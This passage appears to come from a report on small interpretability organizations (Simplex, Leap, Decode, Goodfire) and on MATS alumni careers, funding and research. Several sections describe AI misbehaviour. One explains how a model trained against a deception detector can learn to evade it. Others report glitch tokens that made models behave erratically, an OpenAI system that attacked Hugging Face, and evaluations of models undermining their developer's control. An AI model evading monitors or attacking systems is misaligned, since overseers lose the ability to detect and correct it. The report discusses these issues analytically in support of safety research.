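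The theory has since made more surprising predictions. According to the Simplex (2025) progress report, a network that has learned to predict 29 coins with different biases should at first get worse at predicting a fair one, because a few early heads make a biased coin look likely and the network needs more tosses to recover. Experiments confirmed this, and also that the effect grows with the number of coins in the training data. Another project dealt with attention, which combines information from all earlier positions at once, whereas an observer updates a belief one letter at a time. The researchers calculated how this difference should distort the triangle after the first attention layer. They found approximately that distortion using a method that searches for the main directions of variation without any information about beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026)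 extends the work to data with several independent parts, and Simplex says that transformers store each part separately.

All this is good evidence about small networks trained on data the researchers designed. But nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary text, so the ideal beliefs of a large language model are unknown, and researchers have no known shape to compare its activity with. Simplex acknowledged from the start that real models do not predict perfectly and that its approach might not scale. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) treats it as an open question whether models trained on natural text form similar shapes. Simplex supported this work with a scholarship and computing, which kept Matthew Levinson in independent research.

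### Simplex becomes part of its funder

In 2024 Simplex consisted of its two founders, who wanted to hire two scientists and two engineers. They had seed money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in early commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety donor. The Astera Institute, a private foundation with an endowment of more than $2.5 billion, then became their main known supporter. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) still described Simplex as an Astera grantee in August 2025.

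Simplex's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, offers employment with Astera itself. Simplex now leads the safety part of Astera's program on brains and AI, works from Emeryville, near Berkeley, and has a second team in London. It has also set up a team to look for places where its own theory breaks down, a sensible precaution for a group that depends so heavily on one idea. The advertisement also lists the search for belief geometry in large language models as a current project, so the problem remains unsolved.

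The arrangement gives Simplex a wealthy host with broader priorities than its own. In February, *Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) announced that the institute would concentrate on two areas. Two days later, McCaleb (2026) committed more than $1 billion over ten years to building artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. Simplex is in the same program as that effort.

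### Who got the jobs

The two organizations' updates name few employees and rarely mention where they worked before, so they do not show how many came from training programs and how many straight from universities. Earlier positions are clear for two of Timaeus's recruits. Murfet gave up a tenured post at Melbourne to become head of research. Zach Furman appears as an independent researcher in the October 2023 list of collaborators and as a Timaeus research assistant four months later. The updates give no backgrounds for George Wang, the other research assistant at that time, for Sai Niranjan, the first assistant Timaeus announced, or for Cozzi.

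Simplex's growth is harder to follow. *Simplex Progress Report* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) has five authors, which suggests a team of about that size in July 2025, although some of them may have been outside collaborators. In its job advertisements, Simplex asks for depth in a field such as physics, mathematics or neuroscience and welcomes unusual careers, but the people it hired may not match that description.

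The best-documented moves were out of academia. Riechers turned down a post in Spain that would have led to tenure, and Shai left neuroscience. For people like them and Murfet, the main alternative was a university career in their own discipline rather than independent research or a frontier lab. Timaeus and Simplex created jobs applying singular learning theory or computational mechanics to AI safety, when hardly any had existed before. Furman is the one clear case of a move from independent research.

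These jobs last only as long as a funder believes in the theory. Timaeus came within months of running out of money in 2024, and Simplex could not grow until it found a backer. The Timaeus researchers at Resolution still depend on one funder for now, Coefficient Giving, but singular learning theory is only one of the approaches Resolution is pursuing. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces the arrival of another group, which studies the theory of goal-directed agents and does not want its move taken as an endorsement of everything else there. Simplex still relies on one main funder and one main theory. If belief geometry fails to appear in large models, its staff will have fewer alternatives than the researchers at Resolution.

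In late 2026 both groups are still operating and have far more money than when they started. Riechers and Shai mentor a MATS stream in the San Francisco Bay Area, while Resolution wants experienced researchers and does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for researchers early in their careers, and that recruiting senior people may make it harder for others to start new organizations.

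## Leap Laboratories and Decode Research: two small organizations founded by MATS alumni

Leap Laboratories and Decode Research started with software, whereas Timaeus and Simplex needed funders willing to back a theory. Jessica Rumbelow, a former MATS fellow, founded Leap in 2023 as a company that would sell interpretability tools. Joseph Bloom, another former fellow, cofounded Decode in 2024 as a nonprofit that offers such tools for free.

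### Rumbelow and the glitch tokens

Before MATS, Rumbelow was a research scientist at the University of St Andrews, where she used neural networks to analyze pathology images. She was also finishing a doctorate on interpretability methods that work on any type of model. She joined the program in autumn 2022, according to MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*. During the program, she and another fellow, Matthew Watkins, worked on generating prompts that lead a language model to a chosen output.

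A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and stores a list of numbers for each one. In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped tokens with similar numbers and noticed some strange ones, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". When they put these into prompts, OpenAI's models behaved erratically and often could not repeat the token. The usual explanation is that such tokens were in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training text, so the model never learned how to use them. Rumbelow, who posts on LessWrong as jessica mary, noted in mid-February that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though some of its other models still showed the behavior. People soon called these "glitch tokens", and Vice News covered the story.

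This work brought Leap its first known funding. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a grant of $195,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for Leap's first year. Matthew Gray assessed the application and was enthusiastic mainly because of Rumbelow's research with Watkins at MATS. He noted that others could easily verify and replicate results of this kind. Until the patch, anyone with access to ChatGPT could check them by typing in a token.

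MATS gave Rumbelow a collaborator and a result that attracted money, but she was already interested in the subject. In its company history, Leap Labs traces the idea to 2019, when Rumbelow wondered what her pathology models had learned and found that they had sometimes learned things she did not know. Her cofounder, Jugal Patel, came from finance and had led two earlier startups.

### Leap's interpretability engine

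In its launch post, Leap Labs promised a "universal interpretability engine" that would take a trained model, ideally along with its training data, and produce a readable account of what the model had learned. The company planned to grow quickly, partly because the founders thought alignment needed more jobs nearly as much as it needed more researchers. They hoped that every leading AI lab would eventually use the engine and that regulators would base their audits on Leap's methods. Leap Labs told readers who asked that it would probably charge for access and offer some researchers a free or cheaper version. In the application to the Long-Term Future Fund, commercial uses of the engine were supposed to pay for long-term research, according to *Jessica Rumbelow*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's summary of the grant.

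Leap Labs' first product was much narrower than its plan. The software package it released worked only on image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories. Its main output was the prototype, an image that shows the features the network uses to recognize a category. To make one, the software starts with a blank image or random noise and calculates how a change in each pixel would affect the network's score for, say, "goldfish". It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the score, and by default repeats this 1,000 times. A penalty on very fine patterns keeps the image from turning into noise. The software also estimates which categories share features, since the network is more likely to confuse those. It can also mark the parts of a picture that led to a particular prediction.

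Leap gave the example of a network that diagnoses cancer from slides of tissue. The network's prototype for "malignant" might show laboratory markings instead of abnormal cells. The developers would then know that the network had learned a shortcut, even if it did well on all their test slides.

Critics of this general approach had argued that the generated images were untrustworthy because they caused activity inside the network that no real picture would. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) measured how similar the activity caused by Leap's prototypes was to that caused by real pictures, and reported that the prototypes followed natural patterns. That made the tool more credible, but it is unclear whether anyone paid for it. Leap called its users "very early" adopters and gave no price on the package's page.

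Judging by the available biographies, Leap hired mainly from outside AI safety. Robbie McCorkell, the founding engineer and later chief technology officer, had led engineering teams for more than ten years. Zohreh Shams, the chief scientific officer, has a doctorate in artificial intelligence and is an industrial fellow at Cambridge. Their biographies and Patel's don't mention MATS or independent safety research. Arush Tagade and Sebastian Sosa also worked on research and engineering, but their earlier jobs are unclear. At one point Leap had a team of four and an office in London, and was hiring there and in San Francisco. It created a few interpretability jobs, but perhaps not for the alignment researchers its founders had in mind.

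### From testing models to scientific discovery

At its launch, Leap called scientific discovery a "side quest". One reader was skeptical even of this goal, knowing of hardly any case in which researchers had learned something useful about the world by interpreting a neural network. The reader also worried that Leap might be presenting ordinary AI research as safety work. Leap replied that it would use only narrow models, each trained for one subject, and that such models pick up patterns in large datasets that people cannot see. The reader still thought that methods developed on narrow models might add to the risks from AI, but was not worried about the models themselves.

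Scientific discovery began as a side project at Leap and is now its main business. Leap's original engine examined a customer's model for faults. Its later product, the Discovery Engine, trains a new network on a scientist's data and then uses interpretability to find out what the network has learned. The aim is to use the network to learn about plants or materials. In *The Discovery Engine*, Leap Laboratories reports that the system needs only hundreds of samples and works hundreds of times faster than manual analysis.

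In a startup profile for The AI Conference, Leap listed two discoveries: a combination of plant genes and nutrients that greatly improves roots, and evidence against a basic assumption in meteorology. Leap had 11 research collaborations at that point but was still negotiating its first pilot with an industrial customer. MATS describes the company as venture-funded.

Rumbelow's explanation for Leap's change of direction is that faster scientific discovery is what she most wants from AI. Leap may also have changed direction because research departments were more likely to pay than AI labs, but it has not given that as a reason. She has not given up on language models, since a later post of hers discusses how to find features in them and what sparse autoencoders get wrong, but Leap is no longer selling safety. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS still included Leap among the AI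 safety startups its alumni had cofounded, though that label fits Leap's launch post better than its product for crop and materials research.

### Bloom's route into interpretability

Bloom studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne and took part in the first ARENA boot camp. He then worked independently on decision transformers, networks that choose actions, such as moves in a simple game. In February 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $50,000 for six months of this research.

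Thomas Larsen, the former MATS fellow, assessed the application. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Larsen praises Bloom's first results but says that people generally get more done in an organization than alone. Larsen had therefore urged Bloom to apply to places like Redwood Research and Conjecture, but expected all of them to turn Bloom down because competition was so strong, and thought a grant for independent work was a good alternative. Bloom was not the only one in this position. The same list includes two grants to Lucius Bushnaq and collaborators for research on the structure of neural networks, both made before Apollo existed.

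Bloom also became the maintainer of TransformerLens, a free software library that researchers use to record and change a language model's internal activity while it runs. Neel Nanda, who created the library, later mentored Bloom in MATS 5.0, the early 2024 cohort. In a testimonial on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Bloom calls the program the best way to learn quickly and build a network in AI safety.

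### What SAE Lens and Neuronpedia let an outsider do

Bloom's next project, SAELens, let independent researchers study sparse autoencoders without rebuilding a company's private code. Users can download an autoencoder already trained for an open language model, run text through the model and see which features become active. They can also train their own autoencoders and produce a dashboard summarizing each feature. In 2024, the project listed Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers. Decode Research hosts SAELens on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where about 1,000 people have bookmarked it and nearly 200 have made their own copies.

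Neuronpedia requires no programming. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created the website so volunteers could suggest explanations for individual neurons. In 2024 he turned it into a research platform for sparse autoencoders. According to the post about this change, Neuronpedia had a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Lin worked full-time on engineering, design and product, while Bloom helped with overall direction and product management.

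A visitor might search for "cats" among the more than 50 million features and similar items that Neuronpedia hosts. The page for a matching feature shows the passages that activate it most strongly, how often it is active, and which words it makes the model more likely to produce. The visitor can type in a new sentence to test whether the feature responds to cats. They can also steer the model, which means strengthening the feature and watching how the model's answers change. Every page has its own link, so researchers can cite a feature in a paper and readers can check it. Programmers can do most of this automatically through an interface that opened in March 2024.

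Bloom and his colleagues also studied flaws in the features. As a mentor at LASR Labs, he worked on *A is for Absorption*, a paper about a problem he explained in a LessWrong comment. An autoencoder may have a feature for words that start with E. It should be active on "Europe", but a more specific feature for "Europe" can activate instead. A researcher who relies on the general feature will miss such exceptions, and anyone tracing how the model spells has to include many extra features.

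### Decode Research as an organization

Decode Research brought SAE Lens and Neuronpedia together. One MATS page credits its founding to a participant in the spring 2024 extension, which fits Bloom's dates, but another credits the summer 2024 cohort. The second page probably lists the same founder under the wrong cohort, so anyone counting startups from these pages could easily count Decode twice.

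Curt Tigges was a researcher and software maintainer in this group, though Tigges's exact position at Decode is unclear. A later version of the SAELens page *SAE Lens* lists Bloom, Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin as its four maintainers. According to ML Anthology's *Tigges, Curt*, Tigges also co-wrote SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, with Lin, Bloom and Chanin. In another paper, Tigges, Bloom, Sharkey, Nanda and others argue that sparse autoencoders, the method Decode's software was built for, do not find a single correct set of basic units.

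The software projects are still active. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. A November 9, 2026 post on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes adding 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community. The site has returned to neurons, its original subject, on a much larger scale, and it now offers several tools unrelated to sparse autoencoders.

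Decode's current status as an organization is less clear. It collects donations for "Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more" through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, and its GitHub account has one public project and no public members. Decode looks more like a shared legal and financial structure for the two projects than an employer with a substantial staff. Because the code and much of the data are free to copy, other people could continue the work if Decode closed.

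Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported Rumbelow, Bloom and Neuronpedia, raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability grants because it thought other funders and employers had become more interested in the field. They called the change mild to moderate. A newcomer in early 2024 with the record Bloom had in early 2023 would have found such a grant somewhat harder to get.

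### From Decode to the UK government

In January 2025, Bloom still gave Decode as his affiliation in the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. He then headed the White Box Evaluations team at the UK AI Security Institute, which he described as primarily a mechanistic interpretability team concerned with models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. By mid-2026 he was leading the Model Transparency team, which has a broader task. It aims to keep tests and monitoring reliable when models can recognize that they are being tested, or when their written reasoning no longer reflects how they reach an answer. Interpretability is one of several methods the team uses.

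Bloom therefore worked at Decode only briefly, for not much more than two years at most and possibly for less than one. While recruiting for his team at the institute, he gave his personal reasons for thinking highly of it, though he has not publicly compared it with Decode or explained why he left. He expects governments to need expertise on how to oversee AI if politicians decide to act on it, and thinks the UK could be influential. Even if politicians don't act, he thinks the institute can put pressure on companies by showing where their safeguards fail. He also values its research standards, such as writing down predictions before an experiment, and its rules against significant conflicts of interest. He adds that senior colleagues could often work at a frontier lab but have chosen not to, so they have little reason to try to please one.

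*Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisement for jobs on Bloom's team, emphasizes access to ample computing, models from several companies before their release, and records of how models from different labs reason. Bloom's team tested GPT 5.6 Sol before its release. Nonprofits such as Apollo have also tested models early, but the institute describes its access to reasoning records from several labs as unique.

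The institute requires applicants to Bloom's team to have a record of good work, such as papers, blog posts or other public contributions. It counts open-source software as a further advantage for engineers, and training at MATS or a similar program as one for scientists. Bloom had all of these, so the criteria may partly reflect his own experience. SAE Lens was an unusually complete work sample, because an employer could read the code, see how many people used it and follow how Bloom dealt with other contributors, though nobody involved has said that it got him the job.

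## Goodfire: a venture-funded company that hires program alumni

Goodfire also set out to sell interpretability tools, but unlike Leap and Decode, which stayed small, it raised $207 million from investors in less than two years. Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam founded it in June 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. The company is based in San Francisco. It has been a public benefit corporation since its first funding round, whereas Apollo became one only in 2026.

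Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup that Ho had founded. Balsam was its first engineer and later led its platform and machine-learning teams. McGrath had been a senior research scientist at DeepMind, where he started the mechanistic interpretability team. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), written by an early Goodfire employee, describes these careers. None of the three founders is known to have been a MATS fellow. Their closest connection to the program was Lee Sharkey, the MATS mentor and Apollo cofounder who introduced Ho to McGrath.

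Goodfire first aimed its product at software developers whose language models misbehaved in ways they could not explain. It would show them what was happening inside the model and let them change it, which Deng compared to brain surgery. The simplest way to do this is to add a feature's direction to the model's activity. If x is the activity at one point in a text and d is the direction of the feature, the software replaces x with

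x + sd

where s sets the strength of the change. A positive s makes the model behave as if the feature were more active, and a negative s does the opposite. The weights stay as they are, so the developer avoids an expensive round of retraining and a good deal of trial and error with prompts.

In its early statement on safety, Goodfire also emphasized using the same technique to look for vulnerabilities that ordinary prompts could miss. With a company called Haize Labs, it had strengthened and weakened features to see what a model might do under unusual conditions.

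### Three rounds of funding

| Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Goodfire's main plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | A larger research and engineering team, and better core technology |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | More research, and a platform called Ember |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Tools for training and monitoring models, scientific discovery, and basic research |

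Even the first round was more than four times Apollo's startup grant from Open Philanthropy. It is the only one of the three rounds for which Goodfire listed hiring among the uses of the money. Even so, the staff initially worked for months in a windowless room at South Park Commons, one of the company's investors.

The second round paid for research and for Ember, which gave customers programmable access to the features inside a model. It therefore probably supported both research and product engineering jobs, although Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* contains no hiring plan. Anthropic, a frontier lab with its own interpretability team, was among the investors, so it was helping to fund an employer that would compete with it for the same few researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among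 the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

In the third funding round, investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the backers. Its list is incomplete and does not include Anthropic. Goodfire said that it was growing quickly and would keep investing in basic research, but did not say how it would divide the money between kinds of jobs.

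Goodfire did some engineering on a scale that the smaller organizations could hardly have afforded. Three weeks after its third funding round, it published a post on collecting the internal activity of a model with a trillion parameters, about 15,000 times the size of the model that Sharkey's team took apart in 2026. Recording a model's activity is far easier than explaining it, but researchers have to be able to record large models before they can explain them.

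### Michael Pearce's route

Michael Pearce is the clearest public example of someone who moved from MATS to Goodfire. He earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford, where he studied how populations evolve and how complex ecosystems behave. He then joined MATS 6.0, the summer 2024 cohort, and worked on mechanistic interpretability with Sharkey, who was still at Apollo. Goodfire was just starting up that summer.

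MATS's *Michael Pearce* lists three lines of work from the program. One was on versions of the transformer that are easier to interpret, and ways to "decompile" them. Decompiling software means turning a finished program back into readable source code, and for a neural network it means working out a readable description of the computation from the learned weights.

Pearce also worked with meta-SAEs, which apply a sparse autoencoder to the features that another sparse autoencoder has found. A feature for Einstein, for example, might split into parts for physics, Germany and fame. If many features can be split like this, the first autoencoder has not found the basic units of the network's computation. The same worry was one of Sharkey's reasons for turning to the weights.

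The third line of work was about choosing the size and settings of an autoencoder. Researchers usually want few features to be active at once, but this can favor very large autoencoders with thousands of narrow features. Pearce used minimum description length, a principle from information theory that the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down.

Suppose a small autoencoder has 1,000 features and uses 20 of them to describe the model's activity at some point in a text, while a larger one has a million features and uses only 18. Picking one feature out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and out of a million about 20. Listing the active features therefore takes about 200 bits for the small autoencoder and 360 for the large one, so the large one gives a longer description even though it uses fewer features. A full calculation would also include the strength of each feature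 and the error that remains after the activity is rebuilt.

At Goodfire, Pearce applies interpretability to scientific models, which are networks trained on scientific data rather than ordinary text. The work seems to suit him, since he had studied living systems mathematically before learning interpretability at MATS. Sharkey, his MATS supervisor, was at Goodfire by June 2025 and would have been an obvious reference, but MATS does not say when Pearce joined, so Pearce may have arrived first. The MATS profile shows that he did the program between his doctorate and Goodfire, but it doesn't mention other job offers, so it is unclear whether Goodfire drew him away from a frontier lab, a university or independent research.

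### The rest of the staff

Goodfire describes its staff mainly by their former employers. Its company page mentions founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers who worked at OpenAI, Google and the data company Palantir. In February 2026, Goodfire added that some of the team had left startups and nonprofits they founded. The nonprofits presumably include Apollo, since Sharkey moved to Goodfire with two colleagues.

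None of these descriptions mentions MATS or any other training program, but this is weak evidence about how many alumni work at Goodfire. A company looking for investors and customers has good reason to name OpenAI and Google DeepMind before a three-month fellowship. The groups also overlap, since Pearce could count as a hire from a university, MATS, or both.

McGrath left a frontier lab for a new interpretability organization. According to Goodfire, he gave up leading a research team at Google DeepMind because he thought his life's work required committing himself fully to the company. Nick Cammarata had already left OpenAI when Goodfire announced its first funding round in 2024. The announcement described him as a leading interpretability researcher "formerly at OpenAI" and included his praise for the team. He joined Goodfire later, so the company may not have hired him away from a lab.

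Goodfire also started its own interpretability research fellowship, which it had announced by December 2025. This lets it find people early in their careers without relying on MATS. Fellows at a company also work with a possible employer from the start, whereas most MATS fellows have to find one afterward. It is unclear how many of Goodfire's fellows later joined the staff.

### From examining models to shaping them

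By 2026 Goodfire had two main uses for interpretability. One was scientific discovery, which Leap had also turned to. Unlike Leap, Goodfire has worked with large models that its partners had already built. It examined a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active) and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. The skeptical reader of Leap's launch post had found such results rare in 2023. McGrath had also worked on an earlier one, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero program and taught them to a grandmaster.

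The other use, which Goodfire calls "intentional design", proved more controversial. Developers usually train a model by choosing data and rewards, then watching a few overall measures, such as how fast the loss falls. They can learn little from these measures about what the model has picked up from the data. In its February 2026 announcement, Goodfire proposed looking inside the model for the parts that correspond to an unwanted behavior and acting on those parts. It said it was starting to put more effort into training, which added to its earlier work on editing and monitoring finished models.

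Its main example was hallucination, in which a language model presents something false as fact. Goodfire used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and gradually makes high-scoring ones more likely. To reward accuracy, someone normally has to check which statements are true, which is slow and expensive. Goodfire instead based the scores on the model's internal activity, an approach described in its research post *Features as Rewards*. If that activity differs between statements the model has good grounds for and statements it is making up, software can detect the difference and turn it into a score. Goodfire reported that this training cut hallucinations by half.

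Goodfire has also tried to prevent unwanted behavior by changing the training data. In June 2026 it published *Predictive Data Debugging*, about predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before training begins. This is particularly useful for preference training, where developers show a model better and worse responses to the same request. The model may become more helpful overall but lose a safeguard in a situation nobody thought to test. In September, Ai2 (2026), a research institute that publishes its training data and code as well as its models, described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behavior. An outside company could hardly do this with a model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

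### The objection to training on interpretability

Longterm Wiki reports that Goodfire's new direction set off a debate among AI safety researchers over whether it would compromise interpretability as an independent safety tool. To illustrate the worry, suppose a model makes 100 false statements in a test, and a detector that reads its internal activity catches 80 of them. The developers then train the model to reduce the number the detector catches, and afterward it catches only 10.

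If the detector still finds 80 percent of false statements, only about 12 or 13 are left, and the training has worked very well. But the model may have learned to make false statements without producing the activity that the detector looks for. If the detector now finds only 20 percent of them, 50 are left. The developers see a count of 10 in both cases, so they can no longer use the detector to tell whether they have fixed the problem or hidden it.

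This happened in FAR.AI's experiments with deception probes, which Stefan Heimersheim took part in. But the researchers also found a way to prevent it, which gives some support to Goodfire's approach.

The objection is more serious when developers have no other way to check the result. They can check for hallucinations by comparing a sample of the model's statements with reliable sources. Deception is much harder to check from outside, which is why Apollo's founders wanted interpretability. Developers would therefore need a detector most for deception, but that is also where they can least trust one they have already used for training.

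Developers can reduce the risk in several ways, though none removes it. They can keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking, but all the detectors read the same model, so training against one may weaken the others. They can also run the detector on an unchanged copy of the model as it reads the new model's answers. Training cannot change the copy, but it can still teach the new model to write answers that mislead it. Changing the data puts less direct pressure on the detector than using it as a reward does, but developers who keep adjusting the data until a detector stops flagging problems could create a milder form of the same problem.

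Goodfire justifies the approach by arguing that ordinary training is too crude, because developers who reward only a model's outputs cannot specify what it should learn from them. The results include strange, unintended failures. Goodfire expects more precise feedback to produce models that are better aligned and behave well in situations developers could not test. McGrath published an essay on the plan, *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*, the same day. The funding announcement itself does not address the possibility that models will learn to evade the tools.

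Both sides could be right. Precise feedback may well produce better models, but the detector that supplied it may then be much weaker evidence. That would be a good reason to keep training and monitoring separate. Goodfire works on both, and in June 2026 it published research on monitoring whether a model recognizes that it is being tested.

It is unclear whether the dispute affected who joined or left the company. It does not seem to have caused the researchers from Apollo to leave, who had the longest record of treating interpretability as a safety check. Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun published the third version of their parameter decomposition method at Goodfire about two months after the announcement.

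### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The reported acquisition price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information added in a newsletter the same day that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee.

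*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way. "Valuable" could refer to the company's future price or to its usefulness for safety, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, leaves readers to judge the founders' motives. A sale could have made Goodfire's researchers, including those who came from Apollo and MATS, employees of a frontier lab without their having applied to one.

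The talks are known through The Information's reporting, but OpenAI itself confirmed an arrangement with Goodfire that became public the same week. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named Goodfire as one of four organizations that would send staff to work inside OpenAI, along with Apollo, Transluce and METR (formerly ARC Evals). Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after one of OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

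Goodfire's assignment differs from those of the other three. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception. It plans to share its conclusions with both OpenAI and the public, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and expects to test its monitoring as well.

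Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the main purpose is to monitor, debug and align training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, but is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. He has a point about contract work, since an assessor normally reports to someone other than the company it assesses, and Goodfire will report mainly to the people whose work it is examining.

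Other critics objected to the program as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers talking to employees important because they point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

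These limits probably matter less for Goodfire than for an organization that has to judge OpenAI's conduct. To interpret a model, researchers mainly need the model, saved versions from different stages of training, and the data. OpenAI said assessors would get access to such materials, depending on what each evaluation required.

Goodfire's independence is a harder problem. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has invested in it, and OpenAI recently discussed buying it. OpenAI's rules for the program include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules can limit how a conflict affects an assessment, but Goodfire will still be checking training runs that it is also helping to improve.

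## How many alumni took this route

Five MATS alumni helped found the organizations described so far: Marius Hobbhahn at Apollo, Jesse Hoogland at Timaeus, Paul Riechers at Simplex, Jessica Rumbelow at Leap and Joseph Bloom at Decode. A sixth, Michael Pearce, took a job at Goodfire. These six make up about 1 percent of the 631 participants MATS had counted by September 2026.

That is a minimum, because organizations rarely mention training programs when they introduce their staff, so there are probably other alumni among them. But most of these organizations were too small to employ a large share of the people MATS trained. Apollo's interpretability team had about seven known members, Timaeus had eight staff in early 2025, Simplex's progress report that year had five authors, and Leap had a team of four at one point. Even if all of these roughly 24 people had been MATS alumni, which they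 were not, they would have made up only about 5 percent of the program's 446 fellows up to January 2026. Goodfire is the main unknown, because it has far more money than the others and does not say how many of its staff went through MATS.

There is no complete public count, so any better estimate has to start from surveys of alumni in general.

### The 2024 survey

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, held between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 people responded, or 46 percent of those eligible. Of these, 49 percent were "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4 percent, was working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful.

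More than half of the alumni did not answer, and their jobs could change these figures a great deal. If 72 people are 46 percent of the total, about 157 alumni were eligible and 85 did not respond. The 49 percent with jobs or internships in alignment are 35 people. If none of the other 85 had such a position, the share among all alumni was

35 / 157 ≈ 22%

and if all of them did, it was

(35 + 85) / 157 ≈ 76%

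The same calculation gives a range for each category:

| Current work | Among respondents | Lowest possible share of all alumni | Highest possible share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working or interning in alignment | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 29% | 13% | 68% |
| Either of these | 78% | 36% | 90% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the ranges overlap so much that the survey alone can't rule out that independent researchers outnumbered those with jobs. The true share with jobs was probably below 49 percent, because people whose careers are going well tend to be happier to report on them. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to have a job in alignment, the share among all alumni was about 35 percent. The share could also have been higher than 49 percent if the people with the most demanding jobs didn't answer.

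Neither category isolates new interpretability organizations, a problem that a higher response rate would not have solved. The first groups a researcher at Apollo with a civil servant working on AI safety and a student on a summer internship. It also includes frontier labs. MATS told a reader that alumni on the labs' safety teams had generally chosen the first category, and that some of them had also chosen "capabilities". The survey also covered every kind of alignment work, and around January 2026, according to Ryan Kidd, only about 26 percent of the program was devoted to interpretability.

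The second category is just as mixed. Some people do independent research because they prefer it, and others because they have not found a job yet. In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS describes several alumni who were continuing independent research while they looked for a permanent job. In the alumni survey, 39 percent of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations. The distinction matters when asking whether new organizations drew people away from independent research, because someone who was only waiting for a job gives up little by taking one.

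The survey also came too early to show much about most of these organizations. Hobbhahn, Hoogland and Rumbelow had finished MATS in time to receive it, but Riechers, Bloom and Pearce had not. Simplex, Decode and Goodfire all started in 2024, Goodfire not until June, so the survey mostly covers jobs people found before these three could hire anyone.

The survey is more informative about founders, because respondents could describe in their own words what else had come out of the program. Besides Apollo and Timaeus, MATS lists two other organizations founded by alumni, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. Respondents differed in how much credit they gave the program. The founder of Cadenza thought it probably wouldn't have existed in any form without MATS. The respondent from Timaeus found the program's influence "very hard to say" and thought that something like the group's research agenda would probably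 have appeared anyway, though more than a year later. This is a more modest claim than the one Hobbhahn makes for Apollo.

### Is the figure now 80 percent?

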